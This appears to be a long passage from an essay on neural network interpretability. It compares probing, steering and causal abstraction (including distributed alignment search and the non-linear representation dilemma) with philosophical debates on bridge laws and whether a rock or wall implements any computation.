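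The probes were almost perfect from the earliest point tested, 1,000 steps into training, when the larger models' own outputs were barely better than chance. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. In four early combinations, it made the right answer less likely. It made the right answer more likely in only one, the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would look significant by luck alone, so the single success is weak evidence that steering works. Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal.

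Xun's study gives strong evidence that a probe can read the information, but weaker evidence that the probe's direction has no causal effect on the answer. Xun edited a single layer, whereas Othello-GPT's predictions did not change until Nanda and colleagues had edited enough of its layers, even though the network does use those directions. Parts of the network that still have the old information may undo an edit made at one point. The measurements were also too noisy to detect very small effects in the largest models, the questions were narrow, and a repeat on another family of models covered only two sizes. The study does establish that a probe's near-perfect accuracy does not predict whether adding its direction will change the answer.

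### Requirements for a "world model"

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from decodability and add conditions to exclude trivial cases. In their basic definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, maps its internal state to a simplified description of the world. In Othello the description is the board. They then ask for more:

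- **Learned.** No equally simple function gets the description straight from the input. Statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model doesn't show that the network worked it out.
- **Emergent.** No equally simple function gets the description from the output. If developers train a network to label reviews as positive or negative, it is no surprise to find that distinction inside.
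- **Causal.** The description predicts some aspect of the output, including what happens when someone changes the internal state.

Their example of a causal model is a single neuron in a network that had learned to write product reviews one character at a time. The neuron tracked whether a review was favourable, and researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing the neuron at different values.

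In Othello-GPT, the conditions can give different answers for different parts of one representation. A weighted sum of the input is enough to tell which squares are empty, since a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Emptiness is therefore decodable and causal but not learned in this sense. Disc ownership does count as learned, because it depends on long chains of captures.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect any such representation in a general-purpose language model to be local, meaning that it explains the output only for some kinds of input. They also accept approximate matches. This seems unavoidable, but it means that a network can have a world model and still rely on other rules much of the time.

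### A probe as a bridge law

A probe specifies how a network's state connects to a concept better than most proposals in philosophy do. It comes with a layer, a token, a direction and a threshold, but usually not a stated range of inputs. The training labels describe the input, for instance whether a sentence is false, so a successful probe links the network's state to a fact about the sentence. To say that the network represents the sentence as false is a further claim. A failed probe can't establish that the link is missing, since the problem may be the concept, as it was with "black" and "white".

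A probe by itself doesn't show whether the generalizations that involve a concept hold in the network. In Othello, a move must trap an opponent's disc, and this rule determines which moves should become legal when a disc changes color. Nanda and colleagues could check the network's predictions against the rule because they knew it and had a way to edit the board. A probe's accuracy at detecting falsehood in single sentences doesn't show whether the network treats a sentence and its negation consistently, or whether it avoids relying on what it marks as false.

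Probes are least able to show whether the link would hold in other cases. Held-out sentences are new, but they normally come from the same collection as the training sentences and share its incidental patterns. Testing on other topics and instructions is more demanding, and the lie detector that passed on role-play failed there. No number of test sentences is enough for the counterfactual cases, because a probe only reads the states that the network happens to produce. Testing those cases requires changing the state and running the remaining layers.

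## Causal abstraction: matching effects as well as states

Changing a network's state is informative only if researchers know beforehand what the change should do. If overwriting the state labelled "false" changes the network's answer, that is weak evidence for the label, because overwriting many other states would have changed the answer too. In causal abstraction, researchers write a small causal model that contains the concept and work out what changing the concept's value would do in that model. They then check whether the corresponding change inside the network has the same effect.

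### A circuit with three gates

The standard example is a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and says whether the pairs agree, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two circles and two stars get a "yes". A circle with a star and a square with a moon also get a "yes", since the objects differ in both pairs. Two circles and a square with a moon get a "no". Researchers call this task hierarchical equality, because the subject must judge whether two relations are the same. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons have not.

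They describe the obvious solution as a circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and three gates. Each gate gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they aren't:

- B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄
- C = 1 if B₁ = B₂

This circuit is a structural causal model, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism that computes each variable's value from the values of others. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0, which means "no".

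A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we fix B₂ at 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄. The other mechanisms don't change, so C becomes 1 on the same input. A neural network is also a structural causal model. It has thousands or millions of variables, and most of their mechanisms are weighted sums followed by a simple non-linear function.

### When two causal models agree

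Call the network L, for low-level, and the circuit H, for high-level. To compare them, we need a function τ that translates states of L into states of H, and a function ω that translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the circuit's terms. On the right, we translate the intervention first, carry it out on the circuit, and run that. Both routes must lead to the same place.

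*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates this with an election. The low-level model has 99 voters, two advertisements that a campaign may run, and a count of the votes. The high-level model replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups, and the count with a variable for who won. If the only interventions are running or withholding an advertisement, the two models can agree exactly. But if someone makes voter 3 vote yes, it isn't clear what the corresponding intervention on the groups would be.

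Beckers and Halpern think exact transformation is too permissive on its own, partly because it lets people choose ω separately from τ, which can hide important differences between the models. They expect a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. It requires us to sort the low-level variables into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable, though we may leave some out. The values in a cluster determine the value of its high-level variable, and these cluster-by-cluster translations fix both τ and ω.

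*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proves that any such matching breaks down into three operations: ignoring some variables, grouping others into clusters, and merging values that the high-level model doesn't distinguish.

### The same circuit inside a small network

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network that this circuit abstracts. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Its non-linear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The units in the first hidden layer are

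- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the first two inputs are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is positive. Their sum, p, is therefore the size of the difference within the first pair, and the sum of h₃ and h₄, q, is the size of the difference within the second. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output layer multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and adds them up, so the output is

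y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

We read 0 as "yes" and anything above 0 as "no".

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The last two weights must be negative. With +0.99, two "different" pairs would give 1.98, which means "no". If every input is 0 or 1, the network doesn't need these two weights, because |p − q| already gives the right answer. They matter when differences can vary in size. With p = 3 and q = 1, |p − q| is 2, which would wrongly count as "no", but subtracting 3.96 brings the total below 0.

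To match the network with the circuit, let h₁ and h₂ together stand for B₁, with B₁ = 1 if h₁ = h₂, and let h₃ and h₄ stand for B₂ in the same way. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.

We can try an interchange intervention. The base input, (1, 1, 0, 1), gives y = 0.01, or "no". On the source input, (0, 0, 1, 1), h₃ and h₄ are both 0. If we run the network on the base but replace h₃ and h₄ with their values from the source, y becomes 0, or "yes". In the circuit, the same swap changes B₂ from 0 to 1, and C becomes 1, which is also "yes".

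With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source. We don't have to try them all, because in the formula the output depends on h₃ and h₄ only through their sum, q. The source sets q to 0 if its second pair matches and to 1 if it differs.

The circuit's value "different" covers two states of the network, (h₁, h₂) = (1, 0) and (h₁, h₂) = (0, 1). This is a very small case of multiple realizability, and it is harmless because the later layers treat the two states alike. If they treated them differently, merging the two would break the equation. By the fairly precise standard of causal abstraction, a disjunction of states deserves a single name when its members have the same effects, as far as the high-level model can describe those effects.

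The translation should cover only values that some input produces, so some interventions have to be left out. Suppose we set both h₁ and h₂ to 5. No input could produce this state, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. The rule for B₁ would count the first pair as "same", because h₁ and h₂ are equal. But p is now 10, and if the second pair matches, y is 0.1, or "no", where the circuit gives "yes". Interchange interventions stay within this limit for each cluster, because they copy values from a real run.

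### What a swap adds to a probe

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduce the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. They suppose that it first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. To test this, one can run the network on (1, 2, 3) and replace the state at that location with the state it has when the input is (4, 5, 6). If the location stores x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it stored only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if later layers didn't use it, the output would stay at 6.

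A probe that finds x + y at the location can't distinguish the first case from the last, because it doesn't test whether later layers use the sum. Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

They also tried the method on networks trained to judge how two sentences are related, for instance whether one follows from the other. The sentences contained words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on BERT was right on 88 per cent of the test examples, and a simpler network on 46 per cent. The BERT network's internal states partly matched a causal model that combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences, but the simpler network showed no such structure. This is some evidence that the BERT network did better because of this structure, though a comparison of two networks can't establish that.

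### Why trained networks need new coordinates

People who build a network by hand can reserve two units for each concept. Training rarely produces anything so neat, and one unit often carries parts of several concepts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the difficulty with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where both inputs are 0 or 1. It has two hidden units, which hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

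- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs, since the sum is 1.88 for (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for the others.

The guess that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second fails when the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping in the source's first input gives the small model 1 for both inputs, so it outputs "true". The matching swap of h₁ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

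The network does keep the two inputs apart, even though the guess about the units was wrong. If we rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly x₁ and the second is exactly x₂. If we then swap the first coordinate and rotate the result forward again, the network computes 1.88 and answers "true". The choice of coordinates was arbitrary, so a failure in one set doesn't show that the structure is absent.

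### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues devised distributed alignment search to find it:

1. Train the network on the task, then freeze its weights.
2. Write down a small causal model. Choose a layer of the network and decide how many coordinates to assign to each variable of the model.
3. Pick base and source inputs. For each combination, carry out the swap in the small model and record its answer.
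4. Start with some rotation of the layer's activation space. Run the network on the base and the source, rotate both activation vectors, and replace the chosen coordinates of the base's vector with those of the source's. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the network's answer with the recorded one, and adjust the rotation slightly to make the recorded answer more likely. Repeat this for many combinations.
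6. Measure how often the two answers agree.

The rotation is the alignment map here. Coordinates that don't belong to any variable keep their values from the base. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a leftover space for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

The measure in the last step is interchange-intervention accuracy, the fraction of swaps after which the network gives the small model's answer. A wrong mapping can still score high. In the "and" network, swapping h₁ without rotation gives the right answer for 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source, a score of 0.94, although h₁ is the wrong place to look. The correct answer is "false" for 12 of the 16, so most swaps test the mapping only weakly.

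### What the search found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layels on hierarchical equality. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the networks answered perfectly even for objects that were not in the training data. The researchers then compared three small models. The first computes two relations, "first pair same" and "second pair same", as intermediate steps. The second computes only "first pair same" as an intermediate step. The third stores only the identity of the first object and does the rest of the computation in the final step. All three always give the right answer, so the network's ordinary outputs can't show which of them it resembles. The scores below are for a network with 16 units in each layer and swaps of eight coordinates. Guessing would score about 0.5.

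| Intermediate variables in the small model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First relation only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A search through groups of individual units, without rotation, reached only 0.60 in layer 1 for the model with both relations. By layer 3, the two relations were no longer separate variables, probably because the network had already combined them into an answer.

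The researchers also applied a second rotation to the coordinates that carried the first relation, to test whether part of that space stored the first object. The test scored 0.51, so the network apparently represents whether two objects are the same without storing the objects themselves.

The same check gave a different result for BERT. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi" in place of "car". Geiger, Wu and colleagues found coordinates in layer 9 that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with a perfect score. A further experiment showed that these coordinates split almost perfectly into one part for each word. BERT had stored "taxi" and "car" separately. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the coordinates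 could get a perfect score under the wrong label.

There are two reasons to be careful with the scores. First, the researchers computed them on the same combinations they used to fit the rotation, and reported the best of three attempts. Second, they also applied the search to networks with random weights, which could not do the task. It found nothing in small random networks, but the scores rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A search can find coordinates that seem to have the right effects if it has enough random units to choose from. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a much more general result of this kind for unrestricted alignment maps.

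Researchers have since used the method on larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to the language model Alpaca and let the search determine how many coordinates each variable needs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used it to argue that a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, by ordinary base-ten addition. In both cases the researchers supplied the small model. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) instead tries to find one automatically.

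### Carrying a label from one network to another

Such a search finds a group of coordinates, or block, for each concept in a single network. Another network may hold the same information in differently arranged coordinates, for example because it started from a different random seed. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out which re-codings are harmless. They require that, after re-coding, each concept can still be read from its own block and fixing the concept's value still means holding that block constant.

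Their theorem covers every reversible re-coding. A re-coding that transforms each block separately, and then at most reorders the coordinates, preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks, provided that the labels move with the coordinates. Any other re-coding breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

They show what can go wrong using two one-bit blocks, x₁ and x₂. Let the new code be y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they are equal) and y₂ = x₂. No information is lost, but we now need both new bits to recover x₁. To set x₁ to 0, we have to copy the current value of y₂ into y₁. This is no longer a hard intervention, because the value we write depends on the current state.

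This helps with a puzzle that Geiger, Harding and Icard raise. They describe another circuit for hierarchical equality, which checks whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer from all four inputs. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but its two intermediate variables determine this, because the second pair matches exactly when the two variables are equal. The circuit therefore counts as an implementation of the three-gate circuit under a reversible translation. Many people would feel that it isn't one, and a possible reason, given the theorem, is that the translation mixes the blocks.

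Zaghw and colleagues also ran a small experiment with autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input. They trained one reference network and ten others on artificial data, and kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data well. They then found edits that set a concept to a chosen value in the reference network and applied them to the other four. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the errors after editing were about 0.007 in the reference network and between 0.009 and 0.012 in the other four. The edits transferred well, but the networks' design matched the process that generated the data, and the researchers needed labelled examples to identify the concepts.

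For bridge laws, the theorem means that a label applies to the whole block, not to the individual coordinates inside it. It also softens Kim's conclusion that we can learn little about other structures from findings about one. If two networks differ only by a harmless re-coding, we can translate a bridge law for one into a bridge law for the other. Sun and Toneva's low scores between GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that language models often aren't related in this way.

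### How close this comes to derivability

The alignment map and the rules for reading values off clusters connect the higher-level terms to the lower-level ones, as Nagel's bridge laws do. The requirement that both routes agree corresponds to his derivability condition, since both require that regularities stated in higher-level terms follow from the lower level through the mapping. A probe doesn't have to meet this requirement.

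For the small ReLU network, we have a derivation in something like Nagel's sense. The formula for y follows from the weights, and together with the rules for B₁, B₂ and C it implies that the circuit correctly predicts the result of every swap. For trained networks, researchers usually have only an accuracy score. They have checked the regularity in many cases but have not shown why it holds. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score depends only on outputs and ignores the small model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph, so two quite different small models can score the same if they give the same answers after every swap. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stronger relation in which each mechanism of the high-level model must have its own counterpart in the low-level model. This relation is closer to Nagel's demand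 that every law be derived, but they leave open how often it holds in typical examples.

Few trained networks match a simple model perfectly, and Sun and Toneva object that the exact definition doesn't allow partial explanations. Schaffner used corrected theories to allow imperfect matches in reduction, and an accuracy score below 1 is a natural way to allow them in networks.

Requiring a perfect match would also make it hard to say that a network is ever wrong. Suppose a network handles every pair correctly except one mismatched pair, which it treats as matching. The circuit with three gates no longer fits exactly, but a circuit with this exception built into its second gate does. By the exact definition, the network implements the modified circuit without error. To say that it misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the original circuit even though it fits slightly less well. The frog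 and the pellet raise the same problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we might prefer the original circuit because simpler algorithms tend to predict better, or because the larger system treats the response as a mistake.

The biggest difference from Nagel's account is that causal abstraction requires agreement only for a chosen set of interventions, whereas Nagel wanted to derive all the laws of the reduced theory. Beckers and Halpern describe these interventions as the ones "that we care about for some reason or other". The choice can decide whether a mapping passes. For example, the mistaken bridge law that links temperature to molecular speed passes every test if researchers only heat or cool a box of helium and the high-level model describes only whether the pressure rises or falls.

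In a network, the chosen set includes the inputs that researchers use as bases and sources. A child who can do hierarchical equality with shapes and faces should also be able to do it with arrows. If she can't, we would conclude that she grasped sameness only within a limited domain. Geiger, Harding and Icard apply this standard to networks too. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which finding a task's causal variables helped predict how a model would do on new versions of the task, such as a question about prices that switched to Turkish lira. This is evidence that the variables were projectible, and a high score on the original questions could not have provided it. Outputs within the chosen set can also match through the wrong pathway, which is the subject of *Parasite Features* (2026).

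To use causal abstraction on a lie detector, researchers would have to write down a causal model in which "the network represents this claim as false" is a variable with causes and effects. Part of that model follows from logic; for example, adding "not" to the claim should reverse the variable's value. They would then have to choose the base and source inputs for the swaps. If all of these came from role-play, even perfect agreement between the causal model and the network would not show what the same coordinates do when the network answers the arithmetic questions with brackets.

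## Why an unrestricted mapping proves nothing

Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of a layer, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible re-description of the layer, however complicated. With that much freedom, a match between a network and a simple model is nearly guaranteed, so we learn almost nothing about the network by finding one. Philosophers met the same problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

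### A wall that runs a word processor

Searle argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the textbook definition of computation implies that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. So many molecules move in a wall that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

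Hilary Putnam had given a more detailed argument in 1988 about finite-state automata, simple machines defined by a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996) illustrates it with a rock in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* His example compares a machine that alternates between states A and B with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Gravity and radiation from the rock's surroundings keep changing, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, and the states it passes through in each of the seven minutes form separate groups. If we label the first, third, fifth and seventh groups A and the other three B, the rock has gone through ABABABA, just as the machine would. Other labels would give any other sequence.

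Chalmers objects that implementing a machine takes more than going through the right sequence once. The rule "B follows A" must hold however the rock gets into state A, and the rule might well have failed if someone had moved the rock into the sun at 12:03. A machine can also have states that don't come up in a particular run. If its rules include "D follows C", the rock would have to go to D if it were in C, and nothing in Putnam's construction ensures this.

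Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude his wall. His deeper objection is that nothing is a computer until an observer assigns a computational role to its states. Chalmers answers that observers can choose which description of a system to use, but not whether the description fits. Shagrir notes that even by Chalmers's standard, one system can implement several automata at once. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argues that over a finite time, every open system implements at least the trace of any such automaton, meaning the sequence of states in one run. Interpretability researchers aren't limited to a trace, because they can intervene on the network and see what else it would have done.

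But requiring the mapping to get counterfactuals right is not enough either, as Chalmers shows by comparing two machines. The first works out whether its input is a prime number, then prints 0 in either case. The second always prints 0 without testing anything, but it records all its inputs and has a dial with enough positions to stand for any states of the first machine that the inputs never lead to. Each history of inputs puts the second machine in a different state, so we can label that state with whatever state the first machine would be in after the same inputs. These labels are right for every possible input, so by this standard the second machine is testing for primes, even though it only records its inputs and prints 0.

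To fix this, Chalmers requires that the machine's states have parts, that each part correspond to its own region of the physical system, and that the parts interact correctly in every combination. To fake this with a log, a system would need every part to record what all the others were doing. With three parts, the record would triple at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, which is more than any real object could hold. Chalmers warns that the requirement no longer prevents such fakes if an arbitrary mapping can derive each part's value from the system as a whole.

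### Any network, any algorithm for the task

An unrestricted alignment map is a mapping of this kind, since it can read each variable off a whole layer. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues prove what follows. Take any algorithm that solves a task, written as a causal model. If a network meets five conditions, some reversible re-description of its layers makes it agree with the algorithm about every interchange intervention. The conditions are:

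1. One can put all possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some state of that layer would make the remaining layers give that answer.
4. The network is big enough to hold each variable of the algorithm in its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
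5. The network solves the task.

The second condition serves the same purpose as the log in Chalmers's example. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet this condition, if we ignore rounding.

The map is built in two stages. The first covers the states that ordinary inputs produce. These states can be listed because the inputs can, but a coordinate can take any real value, and there are too many real numbers to list. So the map can give each state its own number in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the entire input, like a serial number. To read off a variable such as "second pair same", we use that number to look up the input and check whether its second pair matches.

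The second stage covers swaps. Suppose the base input shows two circles, then a square and a moon, and the source shows a star and a moon, then two squares. In each input, only one pair matches, so the right answer to both is "no". We then copy the coordinate for "second pair same" from the source into the base. That coordinate now holds the source's serial number, while the others hold the base's. No input produces this mixture, so the first stage did not assign it a network state. According to the algorithm, both pairs now match and the answer should be "yes", so we assign the mixture a state that makes the remaining layers answer "yes". The third condition guarantees that such states exist, and there are enough of them to give each mixture a different one, which keeps the map reversible.

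We wrote the algorithm's answer into the map, so the network passes the test regardless of how it solves the task.

The theorem's fifth condition limits it to algorithms that agree with the network on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't show that "every network implements every algorithm", as people sometimes summarise it. Putnam had made much the same claim about automata with inputs and outputs, that a system implements every one that shares its outward behaviour. He concluded that if having a mind meant implementing the right automaton, it would depend on behaviour alone. The parallel conclusion for interpretability is that we learn nothing about a network from an unrestricted alignment map that we didn't already know from the network's outputs.

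### High scores from untrained networks

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a coordinate can hold only finitely many serial numbers. Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be found in practice, using three kinds of map. The first uses individual units as they are, the second is linear, as in distributed alignment search, and the third is a reversible neural network that can bend the space as well as rotate it.

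The first tests used small networks trained on hierarchical equality, the task of judging whether two pairs have the same relation, equal or unequal. With linear maps, the scores for the two relations fell in the third layer, as they had in the original experiments. This drop seemed to show where the network merges the relations into an answer, but with non-linear maps the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps still scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights.

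One algorithm, which stores only the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, although a perfect map exists according to the theorem. The network's states contained the information needed, since 1,280,000 inputs all produced different states, but the non-linear map apparently lacked the capacity to use it. When Sutter and colleagues trained that map on just 1,000 examples, it scored over 99 per cent on them, but it never got above 55 per cent on the full training set.

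For the second task, Pythia language models completed the kind of sentence that Sun and Toneva used, in which John gives Mary a drink. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB (John, Mary, John, Mary) or ABBA. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The 31M and 70M models never learn the task. After full training, the maps still aligned the algorithm with these two models, but less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training these small models compress their states in a way that makes the information harder to reach.

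The 410M model began to get the task right at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every training stage tested, including stages long before the model could do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. A repeat with five training seeds gave similar results, except for one seed where no map worked and another where the model failed to learn the task.

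Untrained networks don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee these results. They probably occur because the score counts only answers given after a swap, and a flexible map can learn to produce those answers itself. Linear maps may also do this a little, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The network saw three pairs and had to answer "yes" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the others did. One algorithm computes "first and middle match" and "middle and last match", then checks whether either holds. Another computes "middle matches" and "first or last matches", then checks whether both hold. The two always give the same answer. When the network had learned the first algorithm, linear maps in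 the second layer gave that algorithm a perfect score and the other about 0.75. When it had learned the second, they gave the second a perfect score and the first about 0.65. With non-linear maps, these differences nearly disappeared. This is the study's clearest evidence that linear maps can reveal something about the network that non-linear maps obscure.

### Finding a comparison that a circuit never stores

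The alternative circuit for hierarchical equality that Geiger and colleagues describe is small enough to check by hand. Call its two stored variables D₁ (whether the first pair matches) and D₂ (the final answer). Together they reveal whether the second pair matches, although the circuit never computes this:

| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ | Are D₁ and D₂ equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1 | 1 | Yes |
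| Same | Different | 1 | 0 | No |
| Different | Same | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Different | Different | 0 | 1 | No |

Re-describing the state as "D₁, and whether D₁ equals D₂" loses no information and makes the circuit appear to store both relations. But intervening on those relations changes more than the stored values. In the standard circuit, we can fix "first pair same" at 1 by holding one variable constant. To get the same effect in the alternative circuit, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and also replace the mechanism for D₂ with one that compares the third and fourth inputs, which adds the comparison we were testing for. To fix "second pair same" at 1, we have to make D₂ a copy of D₁, which in effect overwrites the final answer.

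### Which maps should count?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. This excludes both the serial numbers in the proof and the re-description of D₁ and D₂, which requires checking whether two bits are equal. That check is the negation of exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute. But some networks store variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained by Róbert Csordás and others to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its magnitude encodes the symbol's position. They know of no such case in a pretrained large language model. This gives linear maps some support, but less than it might seem, because most of the studies they list looked only for linear structure.

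Requiring the mapping to be linear also restricts it less in a large network than in a small one. A rotation of a 16-unit layer has at most 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to store separate answers for a million swaps. A rotation of a 4,096-unit layer has up to about 8.4 million. This may partly explain why even rotations could find apparent structure in very wide random networks.

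A more general restriction would limit the complexity of the map. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* gives an extreme case, in which the list 1, 2, 3 and so on "implements" any machine if we map each number to the machine's next step. The mapping already lists the steps, so the numbers contribute nothing. Complexity does seem to track something real in networks, because the maps that Sutter and colleagues needed for a perfect score on the 410M Pythia model became simpler as training went on. But nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy, for example to decide whether a linear map that scores 0.85 gives a truer picture than a two-layer map that scores 0.97. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it, although description length let them measure both quantities on one scale.

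Some people object to Putnam's rock example on the grounds that "the first, third, fifth or seventh group" is not a natural state of a rock. Chalmers is sceptical because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that the objection could rely on. Fodor's example of money also shows that a legitimate category can look arbitrary when described physically. In a network, maps restricted to individual units, which one might consider the natural vehicles, generally did worst in these experiments, even on networks that had learned the task.

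Chalmers's own suggestion seems more promising. He would require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, rather than a long list of special cases. The map in the proof would fail this requirement because it assigns a state to each mixture separately. He leaves open how to make the requirement precise.

Or we could use an independent theory of content. If we already knew which states represent "second pair same", we could reject any map that picked out different ones. A theory based on selection would rule out the random networks, because no training process had selected their states for anything. It would help less with a trained network, where we would still have to find out which states training had favoured and for what. Theories that derive content from causal role can't help here, because we need the map to identify the causal roles. Philosophers also still disagree about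 simple cases, such as what a frog's fly-detecting state represents.

### Names that the map has not seen

Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on new sentences, but in the main experiments the names in those sentences had also appeared in training. When they tested with entirely different names, they found no alignment with the randomly initialised 410M model, even using complex maps. With the fully trained model, the non-linear map still aligned perfectly and the linear map aligned reasonably well.

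This test distinguished a trained network from an untrained one without banning non-linear maps, so it avoids the main drawback of requiring linearity. However, it needs the right kind of novelty, because new objects drawn from the same range were too easy a test in hierarchical equality. Every object in that task is a random list of numbers, so nearly every test object is new, yet the maps for untrained networks still scored over 80 per cent.

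Passing a generalization test doesn't show that an algorithm is the only one that fits, either. In the experiment with three pairs, the non-linear maps did well on new inputs with both algorithms, although the network had learned to use a particular one. The test can expose a map that has memorised its examples, but to choose between two algorithms that always give the same answer, researchers need a further restriction on the map or a situation where the algorithms lead to different predictions, such as what the network will do after more training.

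### Implementing an algorithm without being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still count an unrestricted match as implementation. On their view, we can use a causal explanation to work out what would happen if things were different and how to bring that about. The map lets us do this for any situation that the algorithm covers. If we want the network to behave as though its second pair matched, we can use the map to find what to change, and we can change that variable without changing the others.

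They add that a true claim of implementation need not explain much. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and rarely just how it behaves on a fixed set of inputs at a single time. A map can help with this only if its vehicles are native to the way the system works. That would also account for the feeling that the circuit with D₁ and D₂ does not really implement the standard one, which on their account is a feeling about what makes a good explanation.

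This position is consistent, but anyone who knows that a network solves a task and meets the other four conditions learns nothing more from being told that it implements some algorithm in this sense. The control is also odd, because to build the map in the proof we must already know what the algorithm would answer in each case. Nagel similarly said that adding a translated law to the reducing theory as a new assumption may explain almost nothing. If someone uses an unrestricted map to argue that a network represents a concept, we can accept this use of "implements" and still reject the argument.

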